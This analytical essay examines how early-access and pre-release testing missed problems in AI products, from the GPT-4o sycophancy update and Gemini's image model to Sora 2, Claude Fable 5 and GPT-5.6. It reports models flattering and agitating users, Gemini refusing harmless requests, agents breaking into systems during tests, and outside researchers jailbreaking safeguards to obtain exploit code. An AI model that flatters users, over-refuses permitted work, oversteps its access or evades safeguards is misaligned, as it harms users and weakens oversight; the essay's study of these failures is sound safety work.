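*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. It criticises Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi for saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in 2024, similarly said he had not joined the company to release things, see what happened and fix them afterwards. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worries that competition leads companies to release products before anyone fully understands how they behave and how people might misuse them.

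The demand for full testing cannot be met literally, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Developers also have a good argument that some things appear only in real use. OpenAI's staff could not have learned from one another how popular ChatGPT would be, and Anthropic could not have simulated attacks that criminals had not yet invented.

Bing Chat is weaker evidence for public previews than Microsoft made it seem. A tester told to hold a two-hour conversation would have had a fair chance of finding the problem that Microsoft called "impossible to discover in the lab". The company also had reason to expect trouble. In 2016 it had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day of its launch because users had provoked it into racist and sexist posts. It would have been more accurate for Microsoft to say that nobody thought to look. That still supports previews, because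 users will always try things that the developer didn't think of, but it also suggests that Microsoft should have thought harder about what to test before releasing the chatbot.

The need for real users also doesn't justify admitting them as quickly as possible. At the rate Microsoft reported, 10,000 people having one conversation each would have produced about 100 conversations of 50 or more messages. Microsoft admitted more than a million people in the first two weeks. The additional users could help it find rarer problems, but they also encountered the common ones before Microsoft had fixed them.

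Consent also matters. People on Bing's waitlist had asked to try an unfinished product, and OpenAI later promised an opt-in phase for testing new models. The Indian users, if the New Yorker's account is right, did not know they were testing GPT-4. Even willing testers can consent only for themselves. Someone who lets an experimental agent read their email also exposes everyone who has written to them, and those people were not told that the agent is experimental.

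## Which problems appeared only after wide release, and why were they missed?

Bing Chat went wrong in long conversations that Microsoft had not thought to test. Other problems have reached the public for different reasons. The developer may have used too few testers or the wrong ones, given them too little time, measured the wrong thing or overruled a warning. The right remedy depends on which of these happened.

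### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users excessively. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

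About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Testing only one change might therefore not have revealed the problem.

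OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, as well as safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. In-house experts also did a "vibe check" by spending time talking to the model. In its account, OpenAI mentions no outside red teamers for this update. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

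The last step was an A/B test with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that, of the handful of candidate versions tested, users preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

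The test assigned versions at random, so the users who got HH should have differed from the others only by chance. Unrepresentative testers, who distort most early-access programs, therefore can't be the main explanation here. A bigger sample wouldn't have helped much either. If a trial of cough syrups measures only whether children like the taste, the sweetest syrup will win, and a larger trial will just make that result more certain.

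The A/B test also couldn't show whether an increase in people coming back daily was good or bad. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may simply talk to a chatbot more.

Many people probably did like the model's manner, as the test had indicated. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some paying users wanted the old model back. OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o after hearing from them, and it retired the model from ChatGPT only on 13 February 2026.

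### The warning before the launch

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite their concern, citing positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) during hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A member of the team said HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

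Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody used the word in the formal review. In that case the testers found the problem and described it accurately, but their description didn't reach the people making the decision.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks an error in training and evaluation made OpenAI's model flattering, and rejects the suspicion that the company did it on purpose. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to consider, and points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. Researchers are used to trusting numbers over hunches.

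It is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision to launch was without knowing how often the testers raise false alarms, and OpenAI has not published a record of this. Their warning meant little if they say that half of all updates feel off and nearly all of those turn out fine, but it should have stopped the launch if they say so about only one update in 20.

However, OpenAI could have investigated the warning instead of choosing between ignoring it and abandoning the update. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its own guidelines for the model and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. A few days spent comparing how HH and the previous version responded to bad business ideas would probably have been enough to check the warning.

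OpenAI's later tests, which measured sycophancy directly for GPT-5, support the view that it had measured the wrong thing before. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better), according to the GPT-5 system card as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, so an A/B test could detect sycophancy once OpenAI counted it. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that is harder for users to notice and perhaps harder for these tests to detect.

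### What the rollback left in place

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also too flattering. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding.

That March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times learned of almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. The cases were not limited to the April update, which was available for only a few days, and it is difficult to know what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

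Too little testing time better explains why this slower problem was missed than why HH's flattery was, since users noticed the flattery almost immediately. But even after wide release, with hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI did not quickly learn how large the problem was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

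After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also planned, "in some cases", an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try a model and comment before its release.

There is little public evidence that this alpha phase took place. A list of "Alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, but TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT Agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025) described it as an apparent accident that OpenAI quickly reversed. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an alpha phase since, though it may have run one quietly.

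Volunteers would be less representative than the users in an A/B test, and people keen enough to volunteer might enjoy flattery more than most. But they could explain what bothered them, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. HH's loudest critics after release were right, even though they were also unrepresentative.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid faults common in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players without specifying their ethnicity.

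Gemini's tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as pictures of people in a particular historical setting. Gemini could therefore put people in a scene who would not have been there. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google has described how its staff and outside experts tested the Gemini language models, but the image feature used a separate model, Imagen 2. Raghavan does not explain who tested the feature before launch or what they tried. He promised "extensive testing" before pictures of people returned. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

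Brin's remark could mean that Google had too few testers or that they tried the wrong things. The second seems more likely, because the fault was not rare. If one request in 25 had a historical setting and half of those went wrong, 150 varied requests would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. A tester likely to try historical requests, such as a history teacher, could probably have found it within a few hours.

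Google may also have had a measurement problem like OpenAI's. If testers checked only that Gemini's pictures showed a variety of people, a varied group would pass even in a historical scene where it was inaccurate, and a model that added variety everywhere would score best. To catch this, the test would also need requests where variety is a mistake. This is a guess, because there is no public record of what Google measured, but it fits Raghavan's description of a feature tuned to avoid the faults of its predecessors.

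Early users of DALL·E 2 rightly flagged its lack of variety in 2022, and OpenAI changed it in response. Corrections made after complaints also need testing, preferably by people who weren't involved in the original complaint.

Lambert suggests that the Gemini backlash would have been milder if Google had published a statement of how its models should behave, including that they should be accurate about history. Such a statement would also have helped testers, who can't easily report a picture as wrong if they don't know whether Google intended it.

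The excessive caution is harder to explain. Raghavan writes that it developed "over time", which could mean during training or after launch. If it developed after launch, early testers could not have seen it.

### Sora 2 and other people's faces

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with a social app for sharing its videos. Users could record their face and voice and then put themselves or consenting friends into videos.

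The Sora team had played with this feature for several months, and everyone at OpenAI got the app about a week before launch. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) reports that colleagues were making new friends through the feature and that testers overwhelmingly felt it was what made the app fun.

OpenAI also had red teamers test Sora 2. The introduction to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions only internal red teamers, but a later section describes outside testers from the company's standing network. They looked for sexual, violent and extremist content, among other things, and for misuse of people's likenesses. The card does not give the number of testers or how long they had.

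In automated tests based on thousands of the red teamers' prompts, the share of unsafe videos that the safeguards blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. Only one category in the published results dealt specifically with likenesses. It covered sexual content, and the safeguards blocked 98.4% of it. The results do not show how often Sora 2 would produce an ordinary video of an actor who hadn't agreed to it.

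OpenAI at first admitted people to the Sora app by invitation, in the United States and Canada, but the trial was still large. The app reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), although some of the people who downloaded it were presumably still waiting for an invitation.

The actor Bryan Cranston soon learned that people could generate his voice and likeness without his consent. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. It said that OpenAI had required consent from the start, regretted these "unintentional generations" and had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

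A small group could have found this fault by typing in the names of a few hundred well-known actors. Perhaps the red teamers did, and OpenAI thought it had fixed enough of what they found. A filter that blocks most attempts can still fail often enough for a famous person to notice. In the test of sexual content, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of attempts, a rate that would let through 16,000 videos for every million attempts. The rate for ordinary videos of actors may have been quite different.

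### Videos of the dead

Videos of dead people caused a separate dispute. Users made fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying crude or racist things, and the app also allowed videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking videos of him. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* also reported that Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

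Testers probably did not miss that Sora 2 could make videos of dead public figures. According to the system card, Sora 2 would not generate public figures from text prompts at launch, but the card did not discuss people who had died. OpenAI later said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, though it thought estates should have the final say. If OpenAI had meant to allow such videos, a tester who made one of Martin Luther King Jr. would have seen the product working as intended.

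OpenAI seems to have misjudged how people would react to Sora's videos. Its employees were poorly placed to warn it because they were mostly making videos of themselves and their friends. The people most upset were relatives of those depicted, who could be affected without using the app. Even a random sample of Sora users would almost certainly have included none of them. Showing 20 sample videos to a few families and estates would have been a better test than giving the app to another 10,000 users.

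Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, had a less charitable explanation. She told NPR that waiting for the estate to complain was consistent with an approach of "asking forgiveness, not permission", and that companies may face little legal risk in letting such videos circulate until someone objects. On this view, OpenAI may have foreseen the complaints and launched anyway, though public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

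OpenAI's policy on consent is also unclear. NPR reported that Altman changed the rules a few days after launch to require rights holders to opt in, but the statement with Cranston says opting in was the policy from the beginning. The statement may refer only to living performers, while Altman's change may apply to a wider group. A tester would have needed to know the rule to report that Sora 2 was breaking it.

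OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and it shut down the app and website on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API. The disputes over likenesses may have had little to do with the closure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to how much computing power Sora used, and OpenAI said its researchers would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics.

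### Comparing the causes

| Possible cause | GPT-4o update | Gemini's pictures of people | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few testers | No. More users would have confirmed that people liked it | Unlikely, because the fault was easy to trigger | Unlikely for famous names and the dead |
| The wrong testers | Not the main cause, because the A/B test chose users at random | Unknown | Yes, for the dead: nobody seems to have consulted families or estates |
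| Too little time | Not for the obvious flattery, but probably for its slower effects | Unknown | Possibly, since most staff had the app for only a week |
| The wrong measurement | Yes. OpenAI measured approval and return visits but not sycophancy | Probably | Partly. The published tests covered likenesses only in sexual content |
| A warning overruled | Yes | No public evidence | No public evidence |

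Three well-known failures cannot show how often each cause is to blame, or how well early testing works in general. They are well known because something went wrong, while developers seldom publish the problems they catch in time. The public would have seen the same three failures whether early testing had caught 97 other serious problems or none.

Hindsight also makes the misses look more avoidable than they were. Testing Gemini on historical scenes seems obvious now that we know it mishandled them, but before launch that was one of thousands of things to try.

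The cases probably also make a shortage of testers look less important than it is. A problem most easily becomes a scandal when many people can reproduce it and post a screenshot, and a small group of testers could have found a problem that common. A fault too rare for a small group to find may harm hundreds of people after release, but they never hear of one another, and nobody may trace the harm back to the model.

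## What can be learned when a model is held back because it is dangerous?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model mainly because it was so good at finding ways to break into computers. The main purpose of early access then changes to helping organisations such as power companies repair their software before criminals get a similar tool. The developer picks organisations it trusts, especially ones where an attack would do a lot of damage, and has little reason to care whether they resemble its future users.

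The developer still hopes to learn from the trusted security teams it gives access to, since it usually wants to release some version of the model later. It needs to know whether the model is useful, whether its safeguards stop attackers and whether those safeguards obstruct legitimate work. The teams can tell it a lot about usefulness and something about obstructed work, but very little about whether the safeguards stop attackers.

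### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to cover its use.

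Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

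This is better evidence of usefulness than most customers' praise because people can check whether a security flaw exists. But outsiders have to wait to check, because software companies usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days to allow time for repairs. Anthropic therefore published totals and a few examples. The Firefox comparison also can't separate the new model's ability from differences between the two versions or in how hard Mozilla looked for flaws.

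Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to assess. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. The partners' total of 10,000 may also be inflated if they relied on the model's ratings.

The scan also produced more reports than open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, could handle. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, though Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were still recent. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Slow repairs are dangerous because these models can attack a known flaw quickly.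 Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a published Windows vulnerability. A red team examining only the model would probably not have discovered how far repairs would lag.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way is sensible for deciding whom to protect first, but it gives a very poor sample of future users.

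None of this work tested the safeguards that a public version would need. The partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws, work that those safeguards would have to restrict. Finding more flaws strengthened the case against releasing the model without safeguards.

### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic wrote in its 2 June announcement that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it judged that its safeguards were ready. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers, or filters, that passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. They covered cybersecurity and most questions about biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity restrictions.

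Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with an average of one every 330 hours or so, and the public could put in that many hours in a single day. Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, but wanted the search to be slow and costly enough that it would notice the attackers first. To help it do so, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

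Anthropic also knew that Fable 5's classifiers would stop some legitimate work, because it had set them to block requests that were probably harmless. It told Fortune that it would improve them after the launch (Nolan, 2026). In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, but a biologist might have run into the classifiers in nearly every session.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access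 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new, because less capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It adds that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after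 Anthropic improved them.

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right way to judge how much harm the technique could do, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards worked. A safeguard has failed if someone gets past it, even if they get only what a weaker model would have given them. The comparison also comes from the company that had just lost its newest product, and without the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew something more.

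The government allowed some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after it went offline. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often. The change, prompted by one report, made Fable 5 safer against a technique of doubtful importance and inconvenienced an unknown number of programmers. It may have been justified to get the model back, but it is hard to tell whether it benefited users overall.

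Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low for added ability. A shared scale might have shortened the June dispute, but companies shouldn't be the only ones to apply it, since each would prefer low scores for jailbreaks of its own product.

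### GPT-5.6's 13-day preview

Before OpenAI launched its next model, two White House offices asked the company to offer it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies.

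Accounts of the government's role differ. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies' participation and that OpenAI had not expected officials to vet each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Both descriptions would be fair if OpenAI sent a list and officials accepted it. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the norm, because it kept the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer networks.

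OpenAI warned that its safeguards might refuse or delay some legitimate requests during the preview. It wanted to know whether partners could still do their normal work, and planned to use their comments to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. This made the preview a more relevant test of a public product than Glasswing had been. However, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Those that did would have met fewer blocks than the public later would.

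Other people and some software attacked the safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private red-teaming companies also started work on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI says in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that before the general release it dealt with everything they found.

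The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the specific techniques, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read OpenAI's exact policies and the reasoning of the system that monitored their conversations, so a criminal would probably need longer. Even so, this may be the most important result in the account of GPT-5.6's safeguards. The preview partners were unlikely to produce it, because they were supposed to be using the model for their ordinary work.

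OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July and updated the preview's system card for the release. Comparing the two versions shows some of what changed. The July version describes a more cautious approach, in which Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It also mentions an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model. The summary at the start of the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes neither point.

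The tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. One measure that appears in both versions hardly changed. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 81.6% of the risky cybersecurity conversations in June and 80.6% in July.

OpenAI had hoped the preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks. In July it acknowledged that harmless users still faced friction and promised to reduce it later, and the card's summary mentions no improvement that resulted from the partners' comments. OpenAI may well have fixed particular problems they reported without mentioning it, but the published record contains far more about what attackers found in GPT-5.6 than about what its first customers found.

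### What vetted partners can show

| Who is using the model | Is the model useful? | Do the safeguards stop attackers? | Do they block legitimate work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners with safeguards lifted, as with Mythos 5 | Good evidence for defensive security work | None, because there is little to get past | None for the public version |
| Vetted partners with the public safeguards, as with the standard GPT-5.6 preview | Good evidence for their own work | Very little, because they aren't trying to get past them | Good evidence for their own work |
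| Hired attackers | Little | Good evidence about the methods they try | Little |
| The public | Evidence from every kind of use | Evidence from real attackers, possibly after they have done harm | Evidence from every kind of use, if people complain |

Testing with vetted partners makes it easier to measure how often legitimate work is blocked. If nobody in the group is an attacker, almost every block is a mistake, so the developer can count the blocks. In public traffic, the developer would have to guess whether someone looking for a flaw in a program owns that program or wants to rob its owner.

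The count may still be a poor guide to what the public will experience. Suppose the safeguards wrongly block 30% of harmless security requests and 0.1% of other harmless requests, and that half of the partners' requests are about security. About 15% of the partners' requests would be blocked, and only one in 300 of those blocked requests would be about something other than security. If security makes up just 1% of the public's requests, about 0.4% of the public's requests would be blocked, but a quarter of those would be about something other than security. The developer would expect far too many blocks overall and would have almost no examples of mistakes that could affect millions of ordinary requests. A group of twenty companies could also miss a problem that affects one similar company in ten.

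Results for Mythos 5 should apply well to Fable 5 on tasks such as writing an essay or planning a project, but poorly on security tasks, where the safeguards differ most. Trusted users can also continue to have different access from everyone else after a general release. OpenAI later let approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity restrictions, although the model could still refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The Next Web reported that access to this program depended on identity checks, monitoring and legal promises about use. Even many satisfied users with this access could reveal very little about how often Sol frustrates programmers without it.

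### Who should choose, and who is left out?

Governments have some claim to help decide who gets a dangerous model first, because they may know from secret intelligence which groups are planning attacks, and they don't have a product to sell. A developer's choices can look self-serving even when they are sound. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and they also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But they run so much of the world's computing that it would have been strange to leave them out.

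But officials who approve customers one by one can reward friendly companies and punish others, and they may take longer than the developer would. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In its view, the June directive did not meet that standard.

The US government has described its role inconsistently. After OpenAI announced the general release of GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. A week earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic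 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The two companies' experiences are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 over a technique that, by its account, unlocked nothing special. Less than a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, even though an allied government's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The difference may have been justified, since OpenAI had worked to block the reported techniques and CAISI had done additional testing. But the public can't judge whether the government treated the companies fairly without knowing what standard it applied. Publishing that standard would probably matter more than deciding whether a company or an official should apply it.

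Most defenders have to wait for access, whoever chooses who gets it first. Anthropic defended Glasswing by arguing that other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards, so the most important software needed a head start. This argument is strong for widely shared software such as Windows, because everyone who installs Microsoft's repairs benefits, with or without access to the model. It is much weaker for a hospital that depends on a custom program written 15 years ago.

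Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, the program included about 200 organisations, which is one in 1,000 even if only 200,000 needed access.

Location made the inequality worse. Ten days after Anthropic announced that Glasswing would expand to more than 15 countries, the government's directive cut off foreign users of Mythos 5, and the first organisations to regain access were all American. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, so partners abroad may have been able to go back to it. During a delay like this, the excluded organisations are not much worse off than before unless attackers can get a comparable model. If they can, the attackers have better tools than most defenders for as long as the delay lasts.

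### The pause on general release

Anthropic continued to limit access to its most permissive models. Only a small set of vetted organisations could use the later Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

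A pause protects people from attackers who would have used the new model, but it also makes the filters harder to improve. In the three days between Fable 5's launch and the government's directive, many users complained that its safeguards were too broad. Partners using Mythos 5 could not have reported this problem with the cybersecurity safeguards, because their version lacked them. Anthropic can still learn from models it has already released, but people may ask a more capable model for different things, and attackers may put more effort into breaking it.

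Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The events of the previous summer support Anthropic's reply. No member of the public was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, or Mythos 5 when it attacked a real software project during a British government test. A company's own staff are also a narrow group to rely on to notice faults. Anthropic is now trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait could give its staff time to find some problems first, though it is only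 half as long as the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

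## How could a program be designed to reveal more?

Anthropic's 14-day wait gives its staff more time to find problems, but a developer also has to decide who should look and what they should look for. Most early-access programs rely on the same people to find dangerous flaws and to show what ordinary use will be like, though few groups can do both.

### Separate groups for searching and counting

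A program could use two separate groups of testers. Experts would search for severe flaws by any method they liked, while a second group, chosen to resemble future users, would use the model normally. The developer would use only the second group's results to estimate how often flaws occur.

Kaur's calculations support this division. Suppose evaluators use 520 standard prompts to test whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 10,000 or one in 20,000. They would learn about 26 times as much from seeing one harmful answer as from seeing none. For harms more common than about one in 750, seeing none is more informative than seeing one. Ordinary use is therefore a reasonable test for common problems, but for rare ones a developer learns much more by finding a case than by failing to find one.

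OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar division of work. OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to estimate how often problems will occur, and relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe problems. It does not expect replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

For a developer with millions of old conversations, replaying them is cheaper than recruiting a second group and covers far more people. The second group is still valuable for studying effects that take weeks to appear, and for testing a new kind of product, such as an always-on agent, that has no old conversations to replay.

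The second group also needs quotas for people it would otherwise miss. Suppose a fault affects 5% of the people in a group that makes up 1% of users. A quota of 60 people from that group would give a 95% chance of including at least one case, while a random sample would need about 6,000 people to include those 60. The developer could then reweight the results so the quota didn't distort its overall estimate. But quotas for twenty such groups would require 1,200 people, some of whom would need support in languages that the developer's staff don't speak.

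A developer can set quotas only for groups it can name. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly objects that choosing outsiders by field of expertise may exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw. Reserving some places for randomly chosen existing users would help, especially if the developer paid them and invited them directly instead of waiting for applications. Many would still ignore the invitation, and the developer should publish how many did.

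### People a program shouldn't simply recruit

Early tests exclude some groups, such as people in a suicidal crisis, for good reason. But this protects them only until the model's release, when they can use it with no clinician watching. Medicine has ethics boards to weigh dilemmas like this. Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that AI research had no widely accepted equivalent. A developer could still submit its plans to an existing board, which would probably ask what participants stood to gain, whether they could freely refuse, and who would step in if a conversation went wrong.

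Recruiting adults who have recovered from a crisis and have a clinician's support may be more acceptable. Their judgement is better for finding bad answers than for estimating harm, because they can recognise a reply that would once have made things worse but can't reliably say what they would have done after reading it.

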